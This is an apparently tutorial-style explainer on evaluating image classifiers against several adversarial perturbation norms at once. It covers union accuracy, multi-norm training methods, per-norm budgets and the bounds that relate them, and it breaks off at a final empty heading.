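# Measuring an image classifier's robustness to several kinds of adversarial perturbation at once

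## Why robustness to one kind of perturbation is not enough

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that takes a picture and returns a label such as "frog" or "truck". An adversarial example is a picture to which someone has deliberately made a small change so that the classifier returns the wrong label, although a person would still give the right one. Modern work on the problem began with *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which described altered pictures that look just like ordinary ones. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) then gave a fast way to produce adversarial examples and noted that networks misclassify them with high confidence.

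Most of the defences that followed deal with one kind of perturbation at a time. An attacker isn't limited to that kind, so a second line of work measures how robust a classifier is when the attacker can choose from several.

### Three ways to measure a change

Any claim of robustness needs a threat model, which is the set of changes an attacker can make. Suppose a classifier f is given a picture x (a list of pixel values between 0 and 1) with true label y. An adversarial example is a changed picture x + δ for which f(x + δ) ≠ y, where the size of the change δ is at most some budget ε. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory of deep learning, makes both the budget and the norm (the way of measuring size) part of the specification, so a model is robust only relative to a given norm and budget.

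Three norms do most of the work in this field. Take a change to a picture of just three values, δ = (0.03, −0.04, 0):

- The L1 norm adds up the absolute changes: 0.03 + 0.04 = 0.07.
- The L2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length: √(0.0009 + 0.0016) = 0.05.
- The L∞ norm is the largest single change: 0.04.

The norms differ much more for a real picture than for three values. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 values. Shifting every value by 8/255 makes a barely visible change with an L∞ norm of 0.031, an L2 norm of about 1.74 and an L1 norm of about 96. Turning four black pixels white instead gives an L1 norm of only 12, but an L2 norm of about 3.5 and an L∞ norm of 1, the largest possible. At the budgets that are common for this dataset (8/255 in L∞, 0.5 in L2, 12 in L1), the first change is allowed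 only in L∞ and the second only in L1. It would be a bit surprising if defending against one of these attacks also protected against the other.

### Robust accuracy is an upper bound

To measure robustness, researchers run one or more attacks on each test image. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly both before and after the attacks.

A successful attack proves that the model is not robust on that image, since anyone can check the altered picture, but an attack can fail either because no adversarial example exists within the budget or because it missed one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, concede that one can never be certain an attack has found the worst example available. Measured robust accuracy can therefore be higher than the true robust accuracy on the images tested, but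 never lower.

Measured robustness can depend heavily on the attack used, even within one kind of perturbation. In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) attacked a well-known classifier of handwritten digits with L2 changes of up to 1.5. Its accuracy was 88% under a standard attack that follows the model's gradients, but 37% under the Boundary Attack, which uses only the model's decisions, and 35% under all the L2 attacks together. Reporting only the first result would have overstated the model's accuracy under attack by a factor of about two and a half. The difference is due to gradient masking, in which adversarial examples exist but the gradients do not lead to them.

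Defences were still being published with overstated robustness after guidelines for proper evaluation had appeared, and *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) counts 13 of them. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) offers a partial remedy, which is to plant an adversarial example in a modified copy of the model and check whether the attack finds it. An attack that misses the example is too weak to support a claim about the original model, though passing this sanity check does not prove that the attack is strong enough. The older checklist in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) calls for a precise threat model and attacks adapted to the defence, and it also describes the result as an upper bound on robustness.

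### PGD and adversarial training

The standard gradient-based attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a random point within the budget around the picture, computes the gradient of the model's loss (its measure of error) with respect to each pixel value, and takes a step in the direction that raises the loss fastest. If the step leaves the budget, PGD projects back to the nearest point inside. It then repeats the process from the new point. In the L∞ norm, the steepest step moves every value up or down by the same amount α, according to the sign of its gradient, and the projection clips each change to the range from −ε to ε. In L2, the step follows the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length. The steepest L1 step changes only one value, which makes PGD slow in that norm. Mądry and colleagues restarted the L∞ version from 100,000 random points around each of several images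 and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. From this evidence, which covers only L∞, they conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better.

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss L small on the training images. Adversarial training, in the form that Mądry and colleagues gave it, looks for parameters that make the worst-case loss small:

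minimise over θ the average of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here S is the threat model. In practice, PGD approximates the inner maximum. For each batch of images, the trainer runs the attack on the current model and updates the parameters on the attacked images instead of the clean ones. The resulting networks kept more than 89% accuracy on MNIST's handwritten digits and 46% on CIFAR-10 against the strongest attacks tried at the time. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) still calls this robust-optimisation approach the dominant paradigm. But because the maximum is taken only over S, the training objective does not penalise errors caused by changes outside S.

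### What training in one norm leaves open

In *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models*, Croce and Hein (2022) tested a ResNet-18, a mid-sized standard network, trained against L∞ changes on CIFAR-10. It correctly classified 83.7% of clean images, 48.1% under L∞ attack, 59.8% under L2 attack and 7.7% under L1 attack. Attacks can miss adversarial examples, so measured robust accuracy can be too high but not too low. The true L1 figure for those images is therefore at most 7.7%, and a weak attack can't explain the low result.

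They also trained the same architecture from scratch against each norm separately, and averaged three runs. The figures are percentages of images classified correctly:

| Trained against | Clean | L∞ attack (8/255) | L2 attack (0.5) | L1 attack (12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 84.0 | 48.1 | 59.7 | 6.3 |
| L2 | 88.9 | 27.3 | 68.7 | 25.3 |
| L1 | 85.9 | 22.1 | 64.9 | 59.5 |

Each model is most robust to attacks in the norm it was trained on. L2 lies between the other two norms, and the L∞ and L1 models are both fairly robust to L2 attacks. Robustness transfers poorly between L1 and L∞. A better L∞ defence does not help much. A far larger network had 65.6% accuracy under L∞ attack but 8.1% under L1 attack. On ImageNet, a much bigger collection of photographs, Croce and Hein tested an L∞-trained ResNet-50 that had 29.8% accuracy under L∞ attack (budget 4/255) and 0.0% under L1 attack (budget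 255).

### From one norm to a union

The effect was known on simpler data well before that. Schott and colleagues attacked a digit classifier trained by Mądry's group, then the only defence widely considered effective. Its accuracy was 88% under L∞ changes of up to 0.3 and, as described above, 35% under L2 changes. When the attacker could change any 12 pixels by any amount (the L0 norm, a count of changed pixels), its accuracy was 0%, compared with 19% for an undefended network, so training against L∞ changes had made the model less robust to L0 changes.

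Their alternative, analysis by synthesis (ABS), fits a separate generative model to each digit and picks the digit whose model best explains the image. Neither of its two versions was robust to every kind of perturbation. Plain ABS had 80% accuracy against L2 perturbations but 8% against L∞, while a version that first turned each pixel black or white had 77% against L∞ but 39% against L2. ABS also scaled badly, and a preliminary attempt on CIFAR-10 reached only 54% test accuracy.

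Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, asked whether a single model could resist several kinds of perturbation, and first built a toy problem in which it cannot. The label is +1 or −1, and one strong feature usually equals it. A large number d of weak features each contain only a slight signal of the label, of size η, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, so they are useful only in combination. An L∞ attacker with budget 2η can reverse the signal in every weak feature at once, but can hardly affect the strong feature, which takes a change of 2 to flip. An L1 attacker with budget 2 can flip the strong feature, but cannot reverse all the weak ones, because that would take a total change of 2ηd, which grows with √d. Each attacker can therefore corrupt the features that the other cannot. Tramèr and Boneh prove that every classifier for this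 problem has an error rate of at least one half, averaged over the two attacks, which is no better than always answering +1.

The toy distribution is far simpler than photographs, as they acknowledge, and results on real data were better. On CIFAR-10, with budgets of 4/255 in L∞ and about 7.8 in L1, models trained separately on each attack reached 71.0% and 66.2% accuracy in their own norms. One model trained on both attacks kept 61.1% when the attacker could use either. Without any conflict between the norms, that figure could have been as high as 66.2%, so the conflict lowered accuracy by about five points. Results on MNIST were worse. A model trained on L∞, L1 and L2 attacks together appeared robust to all three, but its accuracy dropped to 52% under attacks that use no gradients. The network had learned filters that ignore any pixel below a threshold, so the gradient was zero on the mostly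 black background of a digit, and PGD, which relies on gradients, was ineffective there.

One might hope to avoid the trade-off by combining two specialists. Tramèr and Boneh point out that an ensemble of two classifiers, each robust to one kind of change, may be robust to neither. The requirement has to apply to a single system facing all the changes at once. Formally, let Bₚ(εₚ) be the set of all changes whose Lp norm is at most εₚ, usually called a ball. The threat model is then the union

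Δ = B₁(ε₁) ∪ B₂(ε₂) ∪ B∞(ε∞)

with a separate budget for each norm, chosen so that no ball contains another. For each image the attacker may use any change that lies in at least one ball. He may not add a full L1 change to a full L∞ change unless the sum happens to fall inside a ball too. Union accuracy is robust accuracy with Δ as the threat model: an image counts only if it survives every attack in every norm. It follows that union accuracy cannot exceed the lowest of the single-norm accuracies, as *S2O* (2026), a recent training method that reports its results in this form, notes. For the ResNet-18 above it is 7.7%.

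Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, optimised for robustness to the union of several perturbation types and found that the two obvious training methods performed inconsistently across datasets. On MNIST, training on the worst attack for each image (MAX) reached 42.1% accuracy against the union, compared with 34.9% for training on all the attacks (AVG), but on CIFAR-10 MAX reached 34.9% and AVG 40.6%. They attributed this to the fact that each PGD run searches only its own norm ball. Training with a single attack that considers all the norms at every step (MSD) reached 58.4% on MNIST and 47.0% on CIFAR-10, measured with the attacks then available, and was much less sensitive to training settings.

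Six training methods supply most of the union accuracies in the literature:

- MAX, from Tramèr and Boneh, attacks each training image once in every norm and trains on the attack with the highest loss.
- AVG, also theirs, runs the same attacks and trains on all of them.
- MSD (multi steepest descent), from Maini and colleagues, runs one PGD attack that tries the steepest step for each norm at every iteration and keeps whichever raises the loss most.
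- SAT (stochastic adversarial training), which Madaan, Shin and Hwang (2020), in *Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness*, introduced to save computation, draws one norm at random for each batch and attacks only in that norm.
- E-AT (extreme norms adversarial training), from Croce and Hein, uses only L1 and L∞ attacks, one per batch, and when fine-tuning an existing model picks more often the norm in which the model currently makes more errors.
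- RAMP, the method that Jiang and Singh (2024), in *RAMP*, proposed, trains on the worse of two attacks (L1 and L∞ at the usual budgets), adds a penalty that keeps the model's outputs under the two attacks close together, and blends in parts of the updates from ordinary training.

Some of these training methods are much slower than others. In Croce and Hein's fine-tuning runs on the ResNet-18, a pass through the training data took 160 seconds with E-AT and 161 with SAT, against 306 with MSD, 466 with MAX and 479 with AVG. Croce and Hein left the three slower methods out of their ImageNet comparison because of these longer training times.

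## Computing union accuracy image by image

Union accuracy cannot be calculated from the accuracies in the separate norms. Two models with the same L∞, L2 and L1 accuracies can differ widely in how many images they classify correctly under all three kinds of attack. The evaluator therefore has to record whether each image was classified correctly under each attack, then count the images that were classified correctly under all of them.

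### The formula

Take a test set of n images and a list of threat models, such as the L∞, L2 and L1 balls with their budgets. In each threat model the evaluator runs one or more attacks, and usually repeats an attack from several random starting points, known as restarts. Let cᵢ be 1 if the model classifies image i correctly before any attack, and 0 otherwise. Let s(i, p, a, r) be 1 if the model still classifies image i correctly after restart r of attack a in threat model p, and 0 otherwise. Then

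union accuracy = (1/n) Σᵢ cᵢ × ∏ s(i, p, a, r)

where the product runs over every threat model, attack and restart. A single failure makes the product zero. Maini and colleagues computed all their combined figures in this way, taking the worst result over all attacks for each example. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026), a recent defence for networks built from several experts, uses the same definition for its three norms.

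A failure counts only if the altered image lies inside the threat model. Some attacks search for the smallest change that fools the model without limiting its size, and Tramèr and Boneh discarded any result from these attacks that exceeded the threat model's size limit.

The same rule applies to several attacks within one norm, where it can make a large difference. One of Tramèr and Boneh's digit classifiers had 72.1%, 70.0% and 69.6% accuracy against three different L1 attacks. It classified only 62.6% of the images correctly under all three, because the attacks succeeded on partly different images. Reporting only the strongest attack would have overstated L1 accuracy by seven percentage points.

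Restarts matter for the same reason. Maini and colleagues measured 65.2% union accuracy for one of their MNIST models with a smaller set of attacks and no restarts, but 58.4% with the full set and ten restarts. They found that restarts alone lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points across their models.

### Ten images

Suppose a model faces one attack in each norm on ten images, with these results (a tick means that the model is still right):

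| Attack | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | – | – | – | 50% |
| L2 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | – | 70% |
| L1 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | 60% |
| All three | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | 30% |

The average accuracy is 60% and the lowest separate accuracy is 50%, but union accuracy is only 30%. The model classifies images 4 and 5 correctly under the L∞ attack but not under the L1 attack, and the reverse is true for images 6 and 7. An attacker restricted to one norm can fool the model on at most five images, while an attacker who can choose the norm for each image can fool it on seven.

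The table also shows how an error in measuring accuracy for one norm can affect union accuracy. If the L1 attack had been too weak to fool the model on images 4 and 5, L1 accuracy would have been 80% and union accuracy 50%, with the L∞ and L2 results unchanged.

Papers differ in how they define "union" and "worst-case" accuracy, so it helps to check the definitions before comparing two numbers. *Generalist++* (2025), which proposes a method for easing trade-offs in adversarial training, defines union accuracy as the average of the L∞ and L2 accuracies. On the ten images that would give 60%, although only five images survive both attacks. "Worst-case" can mean the lowest separate accuracy (50% here) or the per-image figure (30%), and the benchmark MultiRobustBench has its own worst-case score.

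### The procedure

An image that has already fallen to one attack cannot count towards union accuracy whatever happens to it later. The evaluator can therefore pass only the surviving images to the next attack:

```
survivors ← images the model classifies correctly without an attack

for each threat model p, with budget ε_p:
    for each attack a in p:
        for each restart r:
            for each image i in survivors:
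                x' ← result of attack a, restart r, on image i
                if x' is a valid picture within ε_p of image i
                   and the model misclassifies x':
                    remove i from survivors

union accuracy ← number of survivors / number of test images
```

The denominator is the whole test set, including the images that the model gets wrong without any attack.

The order of the attacks affects the amount of computation but not the definition of union accuracy. If the model above classifies all ten clean images correctly, running every attack on every image takes 30 runs. Running L∞ first, then L1 on the five images still classified correctly, then L2 on the three that remain, takes 18. It makes sense to start with the attack likely to remove the most images for the least computation.

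This shortcut does not give the separate accuracy for each norm. An image misclassified under the L∞ attack is never tested with the L1 attack, so the evaluator does not learn whether the classifier would have withstood it. To report both union and separate accuracies, the evaluator starts a list for each norm with all the correctly classified clean images and removes an image from a list when an attack in that norm succeeds. The images left on every list at the end give the union accuracy. Within each norm, removing images early still saves time.

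Every attack also has to run on the same images. Maini and colleagues used the first 1,000 test images because some of their attacks are slow. If an evaluator ran the fast attacks on 10,000 images and a slow one on 1,000 of them, the classifier would be counted as robust to the slow attack on the other 9,000 images, where that attack was never run. The correct union accuracy would be the one for the 1,000 shared images.

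### What the separate accuracies imply

Sometimes a paper gives only the separate accuracies. They still limit what union accuracy can be.

Write a₁, …, aₖ for the accuracies in k threat models. The upper bound is the one already given: union accuracy is at most the smallest aₚ. For the lower bound, count failures. A share 1 − aₚ of the images fails in threat model p. The share that fails in at least one threat model is largest when no image fails twice, and then it is the sum of these shares. Union accuracy is therefore at least 1 − Σ(1 − aₚ), which gives

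max(0, a₁ + … + aₖ − (k − 1)) ≤ union accuracy ≤ min(a₁, …, aₖ)

For the ten images, 0.5 + 0.7 + 0.6 − 2 is negative, so the lower bound is zero and union accuracy could be anything from 0% to 50%.

The clean accuracy c gives a slightly tighter lower bound. An image that the model misclassifies without an attack fails in every threat model, so the count above includes it once for each threat model. Counting failures only among the images that the model classifies correctly without an attack gives a lower bound of a₁ + … + aₖ − (k − 1)c.

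These bounds are useful when there are few threat models and the accuracies are high. Tramèr and Boneh trained a digit classifier against L∞ changes and against small rotations and shifts. Its accuracy was 98.9% on clean images, and 89.6% and 85.6% against the two attacks. Its union accuracy therefore had to lie between 76.3% and 85.6%, and they measured 83.8%. With three norms on CIFAR-10, the lower bound is usually too low to be useful. In Croce and Hein's experiments, a ResNet-18 trained with MAX had 80.4% clean accuracy, and 45.7%, 66.0% and 48.6% accuracy against L∞, L2 and L1 attacks. Those three accuracies add up to 160.3, which is less than twice the clean accuracy (160.8), so even the tighter lower bound is zero.

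Both bounds relate the measured union accuracy to the measured accuracies for each perturbation type. True accuracies can be lower than measured ones, so the true union accuracy may fall below the lower bound. The smallest measured accuracy is still an upper bound on the true union accuracy for those images.

### Why the union is often close to the weakest norm

In practice union accuracy tends to be near the top of the permitted range. Croce and Hein's from-scratch ResNet-18 runs on CIFAR-10 also covered the multi-norm training methods (percentages, again averaged over three runs):

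| Training | L∞ | L2 | L1 | Average | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | 40.7 | 68.0 | 54.0 | 54.2 | 40.4 |
| AVG | 40.8 | 68.4 | 52.1 | 53.8 | 40.1 |
| MAX | 45.7 | 66.0 | 48.6 | 53.4 | 44.0 |
| MSD | 44.9 | 65.9 | 49.5 | 53.4 | 43.9 |
| E-AT | 43.0 | 66.4 | 53.0 | 54.2 | 42.4 |
| L2 only | 27.3 | 68.7 | 25.3 | 40.5 | 20.9 |
| L1 only | 22.1 | 64.9 | 59.5 | 48.8 | 22.1 |

For the five multi-norm methods, union accuracy is between 0.3 and 1.7 percentage points below L∞ accuracy, so the models classify most images that they get right under the L∞ attack correctly under the other two attacks as well. If the outcomes of the three attacks were independent among the images that the MAX model classifies correctly without an attack, its union accuracy would be about 23% instead of 44%.

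Tramèr and Boneh noticed the same overlap in their own models, where union and average accuracy were close. They concluded that, on most images, the models were robust either to every perturbation type or to none, and suggested that some images are easier to classify robustly, whatever the perturbation. That seems plausible, because an image far from any other class is hard to push into one with a small perturbation in any norm.

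The gap between union accuracy and accuracy in the weakest norm grows when a model is about equally weak in two norms and fails on different images in each. The network trained only against L2 changes had 27.3% accuracy in L∞ and 25.3% in L1, but 20.9% against the union, so it classified 6.4% of the images correctly under the L∞ attack but not under an attack in another norm. Maini and colleagues found a wider gap on MNIST, where their MAX model had 51.0% accuracy in L∞, 52.6% in L1 and 42.1% against the union. Their MSD model on CIFAR-10 had a gap of only one point (48.0% in L∞, 47.0% against the union). Accuracy in the weakest norm is a reasonable first estimate of union accuracy, but the nine-point gap on MNIST is larger than most of the differences between published methods.

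### Average accuracy or union accuracy

Two models can rank differently by average accuracy than by union accuracy. In the table above, SAT has a higher average accuracy than MAX (54.2% against 53.4%) but a lower union accuracy (40.4% against 44.0%). MAX is less accurate than SAT under L1 attacks (by 5.4 points) and L2 attacks (by 2.0), but more accurate under L∞ attacks (by 5.0). In the average, the two losses outweigh the gain. But both models are least accurate under L∞ attacks, so most of MAX's gain there also appears in its union accuracy.

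The 0.8-point difference in average accuracy is no larger than the variation between training runs, so the averages on this network can be considered tied. The 3.6-point difference in union accuracy is much larger than that variation. When Croce and Hein repeated the comparison on a larger network, a WideResNet-28-10, SAT had a clearer lead in average accuracy (56.2% against 54.6%), and MAX again had the higher union accuracy (47.4% against 45.7%).

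Tramèr and Boneh, who define both measures, think average accuracy shows the trade-off between independent perturbation types most clearly. If no adversary chooses the perturbation type and each type is equally common, average accuracy is the share of attacked images that the model will classify correctly. The average also rises when accuracy improves under any one norm and holds steady under the others, while union accuracy may barely change. If SAT's L1 accuracy rose from 54% to 60% and its L∞ accuracy stayed the same, union accuracy could rise by at most 0.3 points. Union accuracy also depends heavily on the norm with the most demanding budget, and researchers choose the budgets.

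For security, though, the average is the wrong measure, as Tramèr and Boneh also say. It gives an image partial credit for resisting two attacks out of three, when the attacker needs only one that works. This can be misleading. The network trained only against L1 changes, for example, has an average accuracy less than five points below MAX's, but its union accuracy is half as high. *Auto-ART* (2026), which describes a tool for automated robustness testing, compares these measures across ten models from the public leaderboard RobustBench. Moving from L∞ accuracy alone to the multi-norm average lowered the score by 12.3 points, and moving to the worst case lowered it by 23.5.

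Adding an easy threat model also raises the average accuracy. The same MAX network averages 47.2% over L∞ and L1, but 53.4% when L2 is included. Union accuracy, by contrast, cannot rise when a threat model is added.

Readers can use the separate accuracies to compute the average, but not the union accuracy. A paper that reports the separate accuracies and the union accuracy therefore gives readers what they need for either measure.

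### Separate searches and mixed searches

The procedure above searches each ball separately, although the attacker's actual threat model is the union Δ. In principle nothing is lost. The largest loss L that an attacker can cause anywhere in the union is the largest of the separate maxima:

max over δ in Δ of L(x + δ) = max over p of [ max over δ in Bₚ(εₚ) of L(x + δ) ]

The same holds for misclassification. Any adversarial example in the union lies in at least one of the balls, so a perfect search of each ball would find it.

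Because real searches are imperfect, MSD's mixed steps could find adversarial examples that separate searches miss. At every iteration, MSD computes a candidate step for each norm, projects it onto that norm's ball and chooses among the candidates. Its search can therefore start in the L∞ ball, move to the L1 ball and go back, which may take it past a point where a search confined to one norm would have stalled. Every candidate lies in one of the balls, so the final perturbation does too, and perfect separate searches would not have missed it.

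It is less clear how much the mixed steps add, because the evidence comes from training with them, not testing with them. Maini and colleagues found that training with MSD had a large advantage over MAX on CIFAR-10, but this advantage disappeared in Croce and Hein's later runs, which used their own implementations and stronger test attacks. An evaluator with spare computation can still add an MSD search to the list, since an extra valid attack can only bring measured union accuracy closer to the true value.

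Croce and Hein also recorded which norm these methods used during training. Both MAX and MSD mostly used L∞, used L1 three to four times less often, and almost never used L2. That is a good reason to leave L2 out of training at these budgets, but a weaker reason to leave it out of a test, because the L2 attack can fool a model on an image that the other attacks missed even if it rarely produces the highest loss.

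### Attacks that combine perturbation types

Union accuracy does not cover an attacker who mixes several types of change in the same image. Tramèr and Boneh studied a limited form of this, which they call an affine attack. The attacker chooses a fraction β between 0 and 1, uses that fraction of the budget on one type of change and the remaining 1 − β on another, and applies both.

For example, an attacker could use half the L∞ budget to shift every value in a CIFAR-10 picture by 4/255, and half the L1 budget to move twelve of the values by a further 0.5 each. The combined change has an L∞ norm of about 0.52, an L2 norm of about 2.0 and an L1 norm of about 54. It is far outside all three of the usual balls, so an evaluation over their union would not include it.

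Against a linear classifier, an attacker gains nothing by mixing two kinds of perturbation, with a fraction β of the budget spent on the first and 1 − β on the second. Let m₁ and m₂ be the furthest that the attacker can push the classifier's score towards the wrong label with the full budget of each norm. A mixture can push it by at most βm₁ + (1 − β)m₂, which is never more than the larger of m₁ and m₂. Tramèr and Boneh extend this result to models that are linear near each picture. It does not hold for every classifier. They construct a problem in which a non-linear model can be robust to the union of L∞ and L1 changes, but no model can be robust to mixtures of the two.

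Neural networks trained on CIFAR-10 behaved roughly like the linear case. Tramèr and Boneh trained a model on both L∞ and L1 attacks, and its accuracy fell from 61.1% against the union to 58.0% against the affine attack. They regard this as agreeing with the linear prediction. The test used 1,000 images, so each figure has a sampling error of about 1.5 percentage points.

Mixing L∞ noise with rotations and shifts reduced accuracy much more. The attack tried random rotations and shifts of reduced size, ran an L∞ attack with the remaining budget on each resulting image, and kept the worst result. Accuracy fell from 65.7% against the union to 56.0% on CIFAR-10, and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST. The argument for linear classifiers does not apply here because a rotation moves the contents of an image instead of adding a bounded amount to each value. Tramèr and Boneh prove that in their toy problem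 this combination is stronger than either type alone, even against linear models. An evaluator who expects such combined attacks has to include them as a separate threat model.

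## Choosing the budget for each norm

Union accuracy depends heavily on the budgets. On CIFAR-10, a model trained with one of the methods already described has a union accuracy of about 40% when the L2 budget is 1.0 and about 25% when it is 1.5. No theory determines the right budgets, and most papers use a few conventional values.

### The budgets in use

The usual budgets, for pixel values between 0 and 1, are:

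| Dataset | L∞ | L2 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 2.0 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 0.5 | 12 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 2 | 255 |

The MNIST row comes from Maini and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, they used 0.03 for L∞, 0.5 for L2 and 12 for L1. Croce and Hein (2021) followed them in using 12 for L1 in *Mind the Box*, and described 0.5 for L2 and 8/255 for L∞ as standard. Jiang and Singh seem to be mistaken in crediting all three CIFAR-10 budgets to Tramèr and Boneh, who ran no L2 attack on that dataset and used smaller budgets for L∞ (4/255) and L1 (about 7.8). On ImageNet, 4/255 was already standard for L∞ when Croce and Hein (2022) added 2 for L2 and 255 for L1.

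Some papers use other budgets. An L∞ budget of 0.03, or 7.65/255, is about 4% smaller than 8/255, and this difference affects one well-known comparison. Maini and colleagues measured 47.0% union accuracy for their MSD model at 0.03, and Croce and Hein measured 41.4% for the same model at 8/255. Croce and Hein attribute the drop to their stronger attacks, which probably explain most of it, but the larger budget may account for a percentage point or so. On ImageNet-100, a subset with 100 of ImageNet's classes, some evaluations use an L2 budget of 1200/255, or about 4.7, which is more than twice the usual ImageNet budget.

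The alternative L1 budget of 2000/255, or about 7.84, has caused confusion. Madaan and colleagues reported 55.0% accuracy under L1 attack at this budget, but they told Croce and Hein that the figure was for a budget of 12. Croce and Hein's own tests of the model fit this correction. Under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, its accuracy was 51.9% at a budget of 12 and 60.6% at a budget of 8. If the 55.0% were for a budget of 7.84, Madaan and colleagues' attacks would have fooled the model more often than AutoAttack did with a slightly larger budget, which is unlikely. Anyone who compares the 55.0% with other models' results at 7.84 will underrate this model by at least five points.

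### When a budget makes a difference

A norm adds nothing to the union if its ball lies inside another ball. Take L1 and L∞, for a picture with d values. If ε1 is no larger than ε∞, every allowed L1 change is also an allowed L∞ change, because no single value can change by more than the total. If ε1 is at least d × ε∞, every allowed L∞ change is also an allowed L1 change, because d changes of at most ε∞ add up to at most d × ε∞. Both norms therefore matter only if

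ε∞ < ε1 < d × ε∞

On CIFAR-10, with d = 3,072 and ε∞ = 8/255, the L1 budget must be between 0.031 and 96.4. Both 12 and 7.84 are well inside this range.

The L2 budget has limits too. Changes within the L∞ budget have an L2 norm of at most about 1.74, so a larger L2 budget would make the L∞ attack redundant. An L2 budget below about 0.22 would make the L2 attack redundant, because the L1 or L∞ ball would already contain every change it could make.

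### L2 robustness from L1 and L∞ robustness

That lower limit comes from a result that Croce and Hein use to justify leaving L2 attacks out of training. Suppose a classifier is robust to every change in the L1 ball and every change in the L∞ ball. If nothing else is known about it, its guaranteed L2 robustness is the radius of the largest L2 ball that fits inside the union of the two:

√(ε∞² + (ε1 − ε∞)² / (d − 1))

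The formula describes the smallest change, measured in L2 norm, that reaches the edge of both balls at once. On CIFAR-10, the attacker changes one value by the full 8/255 and spreads the rest of the L1 budget evenly over the other 3,071 values, about 1/255 each. This change has an L2 norm of 0.218. (Croce and Hein give 0.2188, from a slightly simpler upper bound.) Scaling the change up at all puts it outside both balls. The guarantee therefore covers less than half of the usual L2 budget of 0.5.

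Linear classifiers do much better. A linear classifier computes a score w·x + b and chooses between two labels by its sign. Let m be the distance of the score from zero for some picture. The most that each attacker can move the score is:

- ε1 × max|wᵢ| in L1, by spending the whole budget on the most influential value
- ε∞ × Σ|wᵢ| in L∞, by moving every value as far as allowed
- ε2 × √(Σwᵢ²) in L2, by moving in the direction of w

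If the classifier withstands the L1 and L∞ attackers, m is larger than both of the first two amounts. The sum of the squared weights can't exceed the largest weight times the sum of the weights (in absolute value), so

Σwᵢ² ≤ max|wᵢ| × Σ|wᵢ| < m² / (ε1 × ε∞)

So no L2 change of size √(ε1 × ε∞) or less can flip the label. On CIFAR-10, this limit is √(12 × 8/255), or about 0.614.

In geometric terms, this is essentially the largest L2 ball inside the convex hull of the two balls, which is the set of all weighted averages of their points. The exact radius is

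ε1 / √(ε1/ε∞ − α + α²)

where α is the fractional part of ε1/ε∞. On CIFAR-10, ε1/ε∞ is 382.5 and α is 0.5, so the radius is 12/√382.25, which is also 0.614 to three decimals. Croce and Hein print 0.6178, which does not follow from their formula. The slip is harmless, since both numbers are above 0.5.

The same formulas give these values for the usual budgets on all three datasets, assuming ImageNet pictures of 224 × 224 pixels:

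| Dataset | Values per picture (d) | Upper limit for ε1 | L2 radius in the union | L2 radius in the hull | L2 budget in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 235 | 0.46 | 1.74 | 2.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 96.4 | 0.22 | 0.61 | 0.5 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 2,361 | 0.66 | 2.00 | 2 |

Croce and Hein chose an L2 budget of 2 on ImageNet because accuracy at that budget is still reasonable, around 40%, and because the hull radius is almost exactly 2. They recommend E-AT, which leaves out L2 attacks, when the hull radius is larger than the L2 budget.

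### From linear classifiers to networks

The hull result is exact only for linear classifiers. A linear classifier separates labels with a flat boundary, so if both balls lie on one side of it, every weighted average of their points does too, and therefore the whole hull. A network's boundary can curve into the part of the hull outside both balls, which neither the L1 nor the L∞ attack searches. Croce and Hein point out that common networks are piecewise linear and treat the result as a rule of thumb for them. How well it holds depends on how close to linear the network is around each picture.

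Croce and Hein tested this by fine-tuning an L∞-trained ResNet-18 with E-AT on CIFAR-10, using several pairs of budgets that ranged from 16/255 for L∞ and 6 for L1 to 4/255 for L∞ and 24 for L1. The product of the two budgets was always the same, so the hull radius stayed at about 0.61, while the radius inside the union rose from about 0.13 to about 0.43. If only robustness in the union mattered, the last model should have been far more robust to L2 changes than the first. They measured L2 accuracy over a range of budgets with FAB, an attack that looks for the smallest change that fools the model. The curves were similar for all the pairs, and Croce and Hein attributed the small differences to clean accuracy.

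All of these models started from the same network, which was already fairly robust to L2 changes, and this may partly explain their similarity. But the E-AT models trained from scratch were also nearly as robust to L2 attacks as networks trained only against L2 attacks.

Tramèr and Boneh's affine attack tests this more directly, because the mixtures of L1 and L∞ changes it allows make up exactly the convex hull. Their CIFAR-10 model lost about three points when the attacker could use the whole hull instead of only the union, so the hull result seems to be a good approximation for that network.

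On MNIST the L2 budget (2.0) is larger than the hull radius (1.74), so the rule predicts that E-AT will leave a gap in L2 robustness, and the results show one. E-AT models trained from scratch had 56.4% accuracy under L2 attack, compared with 65.7% for SAT, which does train on L2 attacks. Croce and Hein then fine-tuned an L2-trained model using E-AT with larger budgets, 0.33 in L∞ and 14 in L1, which raise the hull radius to 2.16. After five epochs (passes through the training data), the model had 65.9% accuracy under L2 attack. Its union accuracy was 56.2%, compared with 53.9% for SAT. Training from scratch with the larger budgets gave lower union accuracy. They think this is because the task becomes too hard to learn.

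### Which norm is hardest

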